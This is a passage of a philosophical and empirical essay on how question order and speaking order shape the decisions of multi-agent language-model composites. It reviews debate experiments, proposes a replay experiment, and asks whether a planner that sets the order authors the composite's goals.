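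Overruling everyone can be correct. For factual questions, Dietrich and List point out, the choice between expert rights and unanimity depends on which tracks the truth better. That depends on how competent members are inside and outside their own areas and on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each condition for the patch had an even chance of holding before anyone judged it, and that the conditions are independent of each other, as are the specialists' errors. If each specialist is right 95 per cent of the time in its own area and 60 per cent of the time in the other's, then given the votes in the table, both conditions hold with a probability of about 86 per cent, and the composite should deploy despite the unanimous opposition. If accuracy outside their own areas is instead 90 per cent, the probability falls to about 46 per cent, and holding the patch back is more likely to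 be correct.

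## What has been measured in groups of language models

Most of the experiments below vary who speaks first or where an opinion appears in a prompt, not the order of linked questions. They typically use multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Order can change what such a group concludes, but for different reasons than in List's theorems.

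### Who speaks first

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, set up debates between two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The three responded in turn for four rounds, each with access to all earlier responses, and the group's answer was the majority answer in the final round. The stronger model responded first in one condition and last in the other, with the same models, questions and instructions in both.

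Xu and colleagues formed ten weak-strong pairings from seven models and had them debate 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SuperGPQA and AQuA-RAT. To measure influence, they recorded what each model answered alone, then counted how often the strong model's answer prevailed when the two sides had started with different answers and the debate ended with one of them. About 45 per cent of questions met both conditions.

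| | Strong model speaks first | Strong model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's answer prevails | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Group's answer is correct | 68.78% | 66.43% |

Both differences are statistically significant. Both orders also beat the strong models working alone, which averaged 62.32 per cent.

The order changed the answers more than it changed accuracy. A shift of 21 percentage points in 45 per cent of the questions means the order changed which side won on roughly nine questions in every hundred, or more if some changes cancelled out. Accuracy changed by only about two questions in a hundred because the strong model is sometimes wrong where the weak one is right, and sometimes both are wrong. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the order affects the answers. For questions about what to pursue, there may be no answer key to measure accuracy against.

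The strong model lost more influence by speaking last when the two models were close in ability. Xu and colleagues estimate that a gap in standalone accuracy ten points wider than average would reduce the 21-point effect to about 17 points. They found no sign that the effect of speaking order on the group's accuracy varied with the gap.

Instructions could offset part of the disadvantage of speaking last. When Xu and colleagues told the strong model, which spoke last, to be less agreeable, its answer prevailed in 68.38 per cent of disagreements and the group's accuracy rose to 68.08 per cent, close to the level reached when it spoke first. When they also told the weak models to be more agreeable, the strong model's answer prevailed in 71.43 per cent of disagreements, but accuracy fell to 67.23 per cent, evidently because the weak models had sometimes been right when the strong model was wrong.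 A designer can thus shift influence between components by changing a few lines of the prompts, without changing the speaking order.

The two weak models always answered one after the other, so a strong model in last place answered after two copies of the same weaker model. It may have lost influence partly because those two answers often agreed, and not only because it went last. The number of peers who were wrong also mattered in the experiments by Ko and colleagues, where most models' accuracy collapsed only once three of the five peers argued for a wrong answer. Putting the strong model in the middle, or using three different models, would help separate the effect of agreement from the effect of position.

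### Where an opinion stands in the prompt

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite advantage, with later opinions carrying more weight. Each participant in their debates first answered alone, then read the others' answers in a set order and answered again, simultaneously with the rest. The opinions therefore existed before the experimenters ordered them.

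Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of position by comparing ordinary debate with an arrangement that put the participants with correct answers last. This arrangement requires the answer key, so it can't be used in practice. The table gives some of their results with ten participants and one round of debate.

| Model | Task | Ordinary debate | Correct opinions last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logical deduction | 41.2% | 64.0% |
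| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Geometric shapes | 65.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Logical deduction | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen-plus | Logical deduction | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen-plus | Geometric shapes | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Position made no difference to Qwen-plus on the easier task but still mattered on the harder one. This may be a ceiling effect, since the group was already right 94 per cent of the time on the easier task and had little room to improve.

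Another test held the opinions constant. Zhang and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B 400 times on each of three questions, kept 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to each, and added them to the debate one side at a time. After 40 opinions on one side, about 20 on the other were enough to change the result by 50 per cent. Even with all 80 opinions present, the group's accuracy depended on which side came last. Of these studies, this one best isolates the effect of text position, although it used only three questions and two small models from one family.

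Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that puts the participant whose answer agrees most with the others' in last place, which requires no answer key. It raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points, though often by only one or two. A program that applies this rule has power much like an agenda-setter's. The rule gives extra weight to answers that are already common in the group, which helps when the majority is right but would make a shared mistake harder to correct.

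### How both advantages can hold

Xu and colleagues point out that position in Zhang's debates affects only how models read a set of finished answers, while speaking order also affects what later speakers write.

Suppose component 1 answers first and argues for A. Component 2 would have chosen B on its own, but it switches after reading that argument. Component 3 then reads two arguments for A. Even if it gives most weight to whatever it read last, that text also supports A, so a preference for recent text helps component 1's answer. If all three had answered alone, component 2 would have written B, and the same preference would have helped B if that answer had been placed last.

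This account fits both results, but neither study tests it. The studies also differ in the number of participants (three versus ten), the number of rounds (four versus one) and most of the models. An experimenter could test the account by running the same models both ways, once speaking in turn and once reading finished answers in the same order.

The two results apply to different pipelines. The designer should worry about which component goes first when components write one after another in a shared conversation. If a program instead pastes finished reports into a lead agent's prompt, the lead agent may give too much weight to the last one.

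### All six orders of three speakers

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, tracked the effect of speaking order over a longer conversation. They had three copies of Llama 3.2 play a Republican, a Democrat and a politically neutral American. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated every contribution from 1 to 7 for agreement with a statement about the topic.

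Bandaru and colleagues ran debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant in all six speaking orders. The order had a statistically significant effect on the average ratings in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three participants started further to the right when the Republican spoke first, and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral participant had spoken first. Bandaru and colleagues report the statistical significance of the differences but not their size, so the early shifts could have been small.

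In the debates Xu and colleagues ran, by contrast, the effect was still large in the fourth and final round. One possible reason is that each political debater was instructed to play a role, which kept drawing it back to that role's views, while a model working on a science question has no such role and can adopt another's answer. The closing statements may also have contributed to the difference. In a separate comparison, Bandaru and colleagues found that announcing the end of the debate changed the attitudes the participants expressed, above all the Republican's, so some of the fading may be due to the announcement rather than the ten rounds of argument.

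An effect that fades can still matter if the composite acts early. A group that voted after the opening statements would decide while the first speaker's influence was strongest, and a binding procedure would then keep that answer fixed for every later question.

*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences between orders, but in its design, changing the order can also change which model gives the group's final answer. Three small models, trained with rewards for both their own contributions and the final result, each contributed once in sequence, and the last model's output was the group's answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged from 48 to 78 per cent across the six orders when each model saw only the output just before its own, and from 44 to 77 per cent when it saw all earlier outputs.

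The table groups the six orders by which model came last. Each cell gives two accuracies, one for each order of the other two models. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Last model | MMLU, previous output only | MMLU, all outputs | GSM8K, previous output only | GSM8K, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75%, 78% | 69%, 72% | 93%, 95% | 93%, 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74%, 76% | 76%, 77% | 91%, 91% | 90%, 90% |
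| SmolLM2 1.7B | 48%, 56% | 44%, 49% | 66%, 71% | 61%, 72% |

Most of the 30-point spread comes from letting SmolLM2, by far the smallest of the three models, make the final decision. Swapping the first two models changed accuracy by at most 3 points when either of the larger models went last, and by 5 to 11 points when SmolLM2 did. The spread is therefore good evidence that a composite should not let its weakest component decide, but much weaker evidence about the effect of order itself.

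### How far the results carry over to current models

Most of these debates used models that were small or already ageing at the time. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, the Qwen2.5 family and other models from the same period. Bandaru and colleagues tested speaking order with Llama 3.2, and Liang and colleagues used models with at most eight billion parameters. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout along with some newer models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and a Mistral model from March 2026. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

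In the results from Xu and colleagues, the strong model kept more of its influence when it was further ahead of the others, which gives some support to the idea that more capable models might resist their peers better. But in a composite of equally advanced models, no model would have such a lead, and the order mattered more when models were closely matched. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to current systems, and finding out whether the effects themselves have shrunk would require new runs.

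### When the order of questions changes

A few recent papers vary the order of questions put to a single model. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares models with people in a survey experiment on affordable housing. The researchers randomised whether questions about nearby or distant housing came first. In four models (from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families), the order shifted one of the study's estimates of how proximity matters by between 0.100 and 0.367, all statistically different from zero. The shift among people was 0.036 and could have been due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that models are more sensitive to order than people, because they did not test the difference directly.

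*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones through internal mechanisms that differ between models, successive releases and system prompts. The researchers could weaken this effect by disabling part of a model's internal processing, but in some models this also changed the answers to questions asked alone. They therefore do not recommend the intervention as a fix without testing it on the task at hand.

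*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses a test from research on human surveys. The QQ equality holds if the share of respondents who give the same answer to two yes-or-no questions, either both yes or both no, stays the same when the order of the questions is swapped. It can hold even when the swap changes many individual answers, so the judgments of a component that passes the test may still depend on the order.

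These papers are relevant to the requirement that initial judgments stay the same whatever the order. A composite that asks a component all its questions in one long conversation probably fails this requirement. Using a fresh session for each question removes the influence of the earlier conversation. Because this influence can vary with the release and the system prompt, a designer who has tested one version of a component cannot assume that the next will behave the same way.

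None of the studies described here records a fixed profile of judgments from several language models and then varies the order of linked questions. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist. None of the studies follows a binding answer through a long series of decisions or replaces the planner while keeping the same workers.

### Why debates do not test the theorems

Each benchmark debate settles a single question, so there is no order of questions to vary. The first speaker's advantage therefore does not confirm path dependence, although in both cases something early shapes the outcome.

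Models in a debate also change their judgments as it goes on, while List's procedure keeps judgments fixed. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) measured such changes in three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The models first answered alone, then discussed the question in random speaking order for up to ten rounds, and finally answered again in private, free to change their answers. In one study, the models estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs. The average error of their private estimates, on a logarithmic scale, fell from 0.230 before the discussion to 0.159 after it. In another, they rated 100 research papers, and on 82 of them the private ratings after the discussion exactly matched the group's agreed rating.

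When asked again in private after the discussion, the models gave new judgments, so they had not just gone along with the group for the sake of agreement. A vote taken then would start from a different profile. The new judgments were also better, which is a reason to let components talk even though doing so takes the composite outside List's model. Groups of copies of a single model gained nothing from the discussion.

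Debate can produce judgments outside the range of the initial ones, which no weighted average of them can do. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three copies of a model diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. Each copy repeatedly revised its probabilities after reading one neighbour's last answer. In many runs, the probability of the correct disease rose above the highest value that any copy had given it at the start.

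Pokharel and Dantu explain this by supposing that each copy has an internal belief that keeps pulling its answers towards it, whatever the other copies say. Their mathematical model of this pull predicted unseen runs fairly well for Llama 3.1 70B, but for gpt-oss-20b it did worse than simple rules in which each copy moves towards its neighbour. The explanation therefore fits only some models, but the rise itself shows that a count of the initial opinions does not always predict where a debate will end.

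None of this counts against the theorems either, because they are proofs about what follows from fixed judgments, and no experiment can refute them. Experiments can show how often real components produce conflicting judgments, how evenly the possible orders are split among the results, and whether a working pipeline follows the procedure.

### A direct test

An experiment on these questions could go as follows.

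1. Write several lists of linked questions, with the constraints in a form that a program can check. Some lists should allow conflicts among three or more answers. Others should allow conflicts only between pairs, so that majority voting among consistent components gives the same result in every order.
2. Put each question to each component in a fresh session, and record the answers as the profile.
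3. Find the majority answers and compute the reachable set from them.
4. Replay the recorded answers through the sequential priority procedure in every order, or in a random sample of orders if there are too many.
5. Run the live pipeline in the same orders, several times each.
6. Compare the live votes and results with the recorded profile and the reachable set.

The results of the replay in step 4 must match the reachable set, and a mismatch would point to a programming error. The replay also counts how many orders lead to each result. None of these studies measured the share of real tasks in which the orders divide as evenly as in the service example, which is the most useful number missing from them.

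#### Components that contradict themselves

A component asked each question in a fresh session cannot see its other answers, so it may contradict itself. For example, it might approve all three extensions but refuse to exceed the cap. Theorem 1 still applies to the majority answers, and the experimenter can still compute the reachable set. But the guarantee for lists with only pairwise conflicts and the results on unanimity both assume consistent components. The experimenter should therefore report how many components gave inconsistent answers and analyse their profiles separately.

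Asking each component all the questions in one session might make its answers more consistent, but the order of the questions could then affect them. An experimenter could collect profiles from single sessions and from separate sessions to see whether the gain in consistency is worth the loss of independence.

#### Telling order from chance

Live runs will differ even when the order is the same. Suppose each of the four majority answers in the service example has a 5 per cent chance of coming out differently on a new run, independently of the others. All four would then match the recorded answers in about 81 per cent of runs. An experimenter who did not repeat runs of a single order could mistake the differences in the other 19 per cent for an effect of the order.

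The live runs should also include one version in which the components see the composite's earlier answers and one in which they don't. Without those answers, the results should match the replay apart from chance variation and errors in the consistency check. Components that see them may change their judgments. Comparing the two versions would help identify the cause of any difference between orders.

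| What the live runs show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Results vary with the order, and the votes match the recorded profile | Earlier answers force later ones, as List describes |
| Results vary with the order, although the recorded majority answers are consistent | Earlier answers changed the components' judgments |
| Some results lie outside the reachable set | Judgments changed, or the consistency check missed a contradiction |
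| Results do not vary, although those of the replay do | Judgments changed, or the composite revised its earlier answers |

If the live composite in the service example served only hospitals and kept to the cap, the experimenter would know that something other than the order of fixed judgments had affected the result, because no order produces that outcome. A result inside the reachable set is less informative, because components that adjust their votes can also produce it. The experimenter therefore has to compare the individual votes as well as the final answers.

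#### Measuring the planner's power

The same recorded profile could be used to study planners with little extra computation. The experimenter could give several planner models the list of questions, without the votes, and ask each for an order. The workers would not have to answer again, because the replay already gives the result of every order. If a planner put the cap last in 60 of 100 runs, the composite would exceed the cap in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent under random orders. The planner's ordering habits would then have a power of 35 percentage points over that decision, whether or not the planner had any preference about spending.

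A second round could give the planner the votes and a goal, such as getting the households included. That would measure how often a planner can find an order that serves the goal, and comparing the two rounds would distinguish deliberate control from habit.

Planners that write their own questions are harder to compare, because each new list of questions needs a new profile. The experimenter could still keep the workers the same and compare the one decision that every list must settle, such as whether to deploy the patch. A developer that trains its planner while leaving the workers unchanged, as Kimi does, could already run this comparison by having earlier and later versions of the planner direct the same workers on the same tasks.

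## Does setting the order make someone the author of the composite's goals?

A planner that chooses the order of the questions can decide whether households get the service. This may seem to make the planner, or the person who instructs it, the author of the composite's goals. The argument for that conclusion has four premises.

1. The components' judgments about what to pursue conflict when the composite combines them.
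2. The composite settles its questions in sequence, and earlier answers bind later ones.
3. The agenda-setter therefore selects which result in the reachable set becomes the composite's goal.
4. To select a goal in this way is to author it.

If all of this holds, the agenda-setter is the author of the composite's goals. List's theorems support only part of this argument, because they establish when the order makes a difference but not what it takes to select or author a goal.

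### Causing, selecting, authoring and endorsing

"Setting" a goal can mean several things, and the argument is persuasive partly because it slides from one to another.

- To cause a goal is to make a difference to it: without this cause, the composite would have pursued something else.
- To select a goal is to have a choice that settles it, to know which option leads where, and to choose for that reason.
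- To author a goal is to determine its content deliberately. Authorship comes in degrees, because someone who picks from a list of two determines less than someone who writes the list.
- To endorse a goal is to accept it as one to pursue.

A network fault that delays one worker's answer can change the order and so cause the composite to adopt a goal, but the fault doesn't select that goal. A tester who puts the spending cap last to expose a flaw selects overspending without endorsing it. A component can endorse a goal that the composite would have adopted without its vote.

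By changing the votes, an engineer can test whether a planner model meets the definition of selecting without taking a view about consciousness. In the repairs example, which order puts repair d first depends on the votes. If the planner switches orders so that d still comes first, it is choosing the order for its result. If it keeps the same order regardless of the result, it is only a cause of the goal.

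### Tasks without a conflict

If the majority answers are consistent, every order leads to them, so the agenda-setter's choice of order does not affect the result. List and Pettit note that majority judgments are always consistent when members' opinions are cohesive enough, for instance when they line up along a single dimension. The argument that setters author composites' goals therefore applies at most to tasks on which the components' judgments conflict, and the experiments with language models do not show how common such tasks are.

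Even where there is a conflict, the order may not change the goal. The patch example has three reachable results but only two goals, because two of them hold the patch back and differ only in which defect the composite logs. A setter who switches between those two changes the composite's reason for holding the patch back but leaves its goal the same.

Setters can also have power over consistent majorities if they choose the questions. The chair of the central bank got the conclusion he wanted this way, from a board whose answers to his two questions were consistent in either order. A defender of the argument could cite this case, but it supports the argument's conclusion only for setters who can do more than arrange a given list.

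### The rule behind the order

An order affects the outcome only through a rule about which answers give way, and usually someone other than the person who set the order chose that rule. Suppose the designer of the service composite could have picked either of two rules. Under the first, earlier answers bind. Under the second, the composite removes a contradiction by reversing its oldest answer once. The table shows the result of each rule under two orders.

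| Order | Earlier answers bind | The oldest answer gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, hospitals, schools, households | Keeps to the cap and leaves out households | Serves all three and exceeds the cap |
| Hospitals, schools, households, cap | Serves all three and exceeds the cap | Keeps to the cap and leaves out hospitals |

Changing either the order or the rule flips the decision about the cap. If making a choice that changes the decision were enough to make someone an author, the designer who chose the rule would be as much an author as the setter.

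The better defence of the setter's claim to authorship is that the designer chose the rule once, for every task, before any component had voted, while the setter may choose an order for this task knowing the votes. Both then cause the composite to overspend, but only the setter chooses that outcome. This defence fails if the designer wrote the rule with this decision in mind, or if the setter uses the same order out of habit. So the premise about binding answers does not by itself favour the setter over the designer. The case for the setter depends on what each of them knew and wanted.

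### Five ways of fixing the order

The table applies the definitions to five cases. Each case uses the votes from the service example and treats earlier answers as binding. The votes are a cause of the result in every row, so the second column lists only the other causes.

| Case | What else causes the result | Who selects it | How far the setter authors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot decides the order | The draw | No one | Not at all |
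| The setter knows none of the answers | The setter's choice | No one | Not at all, though the setter can shift the odds |
| The setter knows all the majorities | The setter's choice | The setter | In part, because the votes limit the options |
| The setter knows the majorities and also chooses the questions | The setter's choices | The setter | Largely, because the components can only accept or refuse |
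| The order yields a result that every component rejects | Whatever fixed the order | The setter, if informed | In part if informed, otherwise not at all |

When the choice is made by lot, the composite exceeds the cap one time in four. The person who decided to draw lots chose that risk, and it is fair to ask whether it was acceptable. But nobody chose the overspending itself, because the same person would have made the same decision if the draw had left out the schools.

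A setter who knows none of the answers is in a similar position but can still change the odds. Suppose the setter thinks that each extension has an even chance of winning a majority, that exceeding the cap has a 10 per cent chance, and that these outcomes are independent. With the cap question first, the chance of overspending is 10 per cent. With the cap last, there is a 12.5 per cent chance that all three extensions pass and force the overspending, and otherwise the 10 per cent chance applies, which makes about 21 per cent in total. A setter who puts the cap last for this reason has selected a bias towards spending, but not any particular decision to overspend. Over many tasks, the bias will show in what the composite does.

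The informed setter selects the goal but is not a dictator in the voting-theory sense. List and Pettit describe a dictator as a member whose own set of judgments the group always adopts, whatever anyone else thinks. The informed setter cannot make the composite serve only hospitals, and loses all influence if one changed vote makes the majorities consistent.

A setter who also chooses the questions comes closest to being an author in the full sense. Besides dropping and bundling questions, the setter can write a proposition that no component had considered, such as extending the service to prisons, and put it to a vote. The components can still reject it, but a legislator who drafts a bill is its author even though parliament has to pass it, and the setter is likewise the author of a goal that it words and the components accept.

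The components' unanimous rejection of exceeding the cap shows that they did not author the overspending, but it does not show that whoever put the cap last did. When the order is drawn by lot, the same unanimously rejected result occurs a quarter of the time and has no author. List similarly argues that attributing responsibility to a company or a machine may fill a gap that would otherwise remain, but that this alone does not establish that the company or machine is responsible. An informed setter is the author of the overspending because the setter aimed at it, and would be just as much its author if one component had agreed to it.

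### What the components endorse

The votes are limited evidence of endorsement. In the service example, 18 of the 24 orders give a result that matches one component's complete view, so that component endorses it. The other two would have preferred a different result, but their judgments do not indicate how much they mind this one. List and Pettit point out that a set of judgments identifies the result its holder likes best, but not how the holder ranks the rest.

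Whether a majority would support the setter's chosen result depends on how the components rank the possible results, and their judgments alone do not determine those rankings. In the patch example, which has the same structure as the court case, suppose that each component ranks its own view first and that components 1 and 2 both rank component 3's view second. Component 3's view, that the patch is harmless but does not repair the fault, then beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. A setter who gets this result by asking about the repair last has picked the one that a majority would choose over any alternative. Under some other rankings consistent with the same judgments, the three results form a cycle, and no order produces a result with such support.

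A setter can choose the same order, given the same votes, with or without the components' backing. If the components had agreed in advance which questions take priority, they would also have endorsed the order, and the setter would be carrying out their decision. Endorsing the priorities and the order would not make the components authors of the result, but it would weaken the complaint that the setter imposed a goal on them.

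### When a settled judgment is not yet a goal

The argument's third premise assumes that a result of the procedure becomes a goal. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, holds that a group agent must not only accept propositions but also act flexibly, as its goals require, across varied scenarios. By this standard, the composite has the goal of serving hospitals if it looks for another supplier when the first one withdraws. If it merely logs a failure and moves to the next entry, its decision to serve hospitals was closer to a checklist item than a goal.

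The same test casts doubt on whether the composite has a goal of overspending. Suppose a donor raises the cap until the money covers all three extensions. A composite that aimed to overspend would look for something else to buy. In any ordinary design, the composite would serve the three groups and stop, because it accepted the overspending only in order to serve them. Its goals were then the extensions, each of which had a majority, and every component rejected the overspending that resulted from pursuing them all. The four repairs provide a clearer example. Under some orders the composite works on d before c, although every component ranks c ahead of d, so the judgment they all reject is about what to pursue first.

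Goals also last, but the result of one run may not. If the composite plans its service every week using a random order, it may drop the households one week and the schools the next. It makes a decision each week but has no stable aim concerning households. Now suppose that an informed planner chooses the order every week and that, although the votes change, households get the service whenever some order allows it. There is now a stable aim that the components' votes don't explain. An observer could best predict next week's plan by assuming that the planner is trying to get households served.

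This matters because, for List, successfully interpreting something as an agent is evidence that it is one. In the weekly example, the evidence supports ascribing the aim to the planner at least as strongly as to the composite. A setter who steers repeatedly therefore has a better claim to authorship than one who chooses the order well once, and that claim is easier to check.

### How long is the menu?

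The most direct objection to equating selection with authorship is that the set of reachable outcomes depends on the components' votes, and the setter can only choose from that set. On this view, choosing an outcome no more makes the setter its author than ordering a dish makes a diner its creator.

The weight of this objection depends on how far the votes narrow the possibilities before the order narrows them to one. A rough way to compare their effects is to count how many times each halves the number of possibilities. If the votes cut eight possibilities to two and the order cuts those to one, the votes account for two of the three halvings.

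| Example | Permitted results | Reachable results | Halvings due to the votes | Halvings due to the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service under a cap | 15 | 4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Patch | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Ranking four repairs | 24 | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Exactly one of three tools, each with one supporter | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 100 hours among three tasks, with medians two hours over | 5,151 | 6 | 9.7 | 2.6 |

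In the 100-hour budget, the components determine how 98 hours are spent and the setter decides only where the other two go, so it would be absurd to call the setter the author of that budget. In the service and repairs examples, the votes and the order contribute about equally to the result. With the three tools, the votes exclude nothing, so the setter can choose any result.

The measure is crude because it counts every permitted result as equally important, although leaving out hospitals may matter far more than moving an hour of computing time. It also depends on the list of questions, since adding an unconnected question with a clear majority adds one halving to the votes' share and none to the order's. Still, it shows that the diner comparison does not settle the question, because the objection is strong when the components nearly agree but weak when their votes cancel out.

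Some results also combine the components' proposals instead of just selecting one. An editor who picks and arranges other people's poems is the author of the anthology, though not of any poem in it. Serving all three groups and exceeding the cap is a similar combination. A majority backed each extension, but no component proposed the whole, and if an informed setter put the cap last, only the setter intended it.

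### When the planner follows instructions

A planner usually works for someone. If a designer tells it to get the households served, it can use any of the 18 orders that do so. Another competent planner might use a different one, but the composite would still serve the households. If the designer had asked for the households to be left out, the planner would have used one of the other six orders. The designer therefore selects the goal, and the planner selects an order that achieves it, because the goal depends on the instruction and not on which planner carries it out.

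*Group Agency* explains this kind of control with a flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a group can ensure that one of its members will do something, while a particular member does it. The designer's instruction is like the boiling, and the planner's choice of order is like the molecule's impact. Both are causes, at different levels, and identifying one does not rule out the other.

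The designer who instructs the planner is the author of the composite's goals only as far as the instruction specifies them. A designer who asks for the fastest possible plan, and gets an order that happens to end with the cap, has caused the overspending but did not select it. Neither did the planner, if it chose that order only for speed. A designer who asks for "a good expansion plan" has authored the planner's discretion but left the choice of goal open, so any selecting falls to the planner.

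A designer's role can also change after the system is running. Suppose the designer replays the recorded votes, learns that the composite overspends because the planner tends to put the cap last, and keeps the planner because they welcome the extra spending. From then on, the designer is choosing a policy of overspending, even though the planner's behavior has not changed.

### Whose goal is it if no member holds it?

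The question of authorship depends partly on whether a group can have goals of its own, which is disputed. List and Pettit think it can. They hold that a group has some autonomy from its members because its attitude on an issue depends on the members' attitudes across issues, not on their attitudes to that issue alone. List adds that it may not always be plausible to hold the members responsible when a group acts on an attitude none of them shares.

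In the service example, however, path dependence means that the components' judgments on all four questions leave four results possible until the order is fixed. List allows for this when he says that what a group's members do determines what the group does "under the relevant organizational structure". If a designer fixed the order long ago, it is part of that structure, and the components' judgments then determine the result. If a planner picks a new order for each task, the structure and the judgments don't determine the result without the planner's choice. The composite's apparent autonomy from its members may then be dependence on the planner.

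Critics doubt that group agents are autonomous from their members. According to *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), the core argument of *Group Agency* is invalid. The argument starts from the facts that group agents must often believe what few of their members believe, and that a group's beliefs on some propositions often depend on its members' attitudes to other propositions. It concludes that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about their members and cannot be predicted from them.

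The service example supports the criticism of the claim about prediction. When the cap comes last, the composite accepts a proposition that no component accepts, and does so because of their votes on other propositions, so both of the starting facts hold. But anyone who knows the votes, the constraint and the order can work out the result in four steps. List and Pettit's defenders can reply that the order is not a fact about what the members think. They are right, but this attributes the unexplained part of the group's attitude to the setter and doesn't show that the group supplied it.

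The philosopher Kirk Ludwig takes individualism further in two books, *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) and *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017). On his analysis, "we built a boat" means roughly that each of us contributed to the building, and it doesn't require an additional agent called "we". He extends this approach to institutions, where people act in roles that others accept. Applied to a composite, it would replace "the composite decided to serve everyone" with an account of who voted for what and who arranged the questions. The group would have no separate goal for anyone to author, but the account would include the setter's contribution as well as the votes. However, the analysis requires contributors who are themselves agents, and a language model that answers one question in a fresh session may not be one.

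Thomas Hobbes offered an older model, in which a group becomes an agent by authorising someone to speak and act for it. Pettit considers this too thin, because everything it implies about the group can be restated in terms of individuals. The more a setter knows and the more freely it can choose, the closer a composite comes to Hobbes's arrangement. This creates a tension in the argument for authorship, because the more the setter controls the goal, the less reason there is to call it the composite's goal rather than the setter's, pursued with the composite as a tool. The goal can be both the setter's and the composite's if the composite keeps pursuing it flexibly after the setter has left, as an employee can adopt an aim that a manager chose.

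The composite itself might be the author of its goals. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are conversable agents and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible for their actions. An engineer who asks a composite why it overspent can find part of the answer in its log. The composite exceeded the cap because it had accepted three extensions, and it had accepted those because majorities favoured them. But the votes don't explain why the extensions came before the cap, and that order decided the result. Only the setter's reasons, if there were any, can explain the order, so the composite's own explanation is incomplete.

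### What designers answer for

Authorship and responsibility overlap, but they differ because people can be responsible for harm they never chose. List argues that people can bear responsibility for what an AI system does only so far as they have played one of several roles. They may have enacted its behaviour, as a knowing and willing operator does, authorised it, as an owner or regulator does, or designed the system. Human agenda-setters can occupy any of these roles. A programmer who writes the workflow is a designer, a manager who approves it authorises it, and an operator who reorders the questions for a particular task is close to enacting the result.

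List also argues that helping to shape a system does not automatically make someone responsible for what it does. Parents help to make their children who they are, but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The comparison suits someone who built a general-purpose planner years ago. But an operator who sees the votes and picks an order today is much more like a person who steers a conversation towards a decision and then calls for a vote than like a parent.

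The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines cannot predict what the machines will do and therefore cannot be held responsible for it. List thinks that unpredictability alone does not excuse them. It is a particularly weak excuse for the sequential procedure. Four questions have at most 16 patterns of majority answers and 24 orders, so a designer could compute all 384 outcomes before releasing the system. The designer cannot know in advance which pattern will occur, and so is not to blame for selecting a particular result, but is hardly excused for ignoring what the chosen order does to each pattern.

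Sometimes nobody bears enough responsibility to match a harm, which theorists call a responsibility gap. List cites the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. A composite whose order depends on which worker finishes first could leave a similar gap, because it could make a harmful decision that nobody chose even though everyone involved took reasonable care.

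*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Composites give some reason to separate questions of knowledge from questions of control. People may not know what an order will lead to, or the person who answers for the system may not be the one whose choices control it. Publishing the votes and the replayed results would help people see what an order leads to, but it would not give a supervisor any control over a planner that sets the order alone.

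For high-stakes settings, List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, someone has agreed to take over liability, or both. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking quality. He also argues that transfers of liability plausibly fill the gaps only by applying independently justified norms of group responsibility, so AI would need no special norms. Whichever is right, accepting liability for a result is different from authoring it. For example, a company can accept liability for overspending that no one authored because it resulted from a random order.

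### The claim that survives

Setting the order does not by itself make someone the author of a composite's goals. The agenda-setter may not know how the order affects the result, may be following someone else's instructions, or may face majorities so consistent that every order gives the same result. A random order can also give the composite a goal that has no author, even one that every component rejects.

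Despite these objections, someone who sets the order can be an author of the composite's goal, though not necessarily the only one. This happens when the components' judgments conflict, earlier answers bind, and the setter can tell where the available orders lead, picks one because of the goal it produces, and the composite then pursues that goal flexibly. The setter's share of the authorship grows as the votes leave more results open, and it is largest when the result is a combination that no component proposed. Anyone who instructed the setter to produce that goal, or chose the binding rule to produce it, is also an author.

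The claim that setting the order makes an agent the author of the composite's goals is strongest when the agent both writes and orders the questions, task after task, toward the same end. The components can then shape the goal only by refusing what the agent proposes, and the agent can take away much of that power by bundling or omitting questions.

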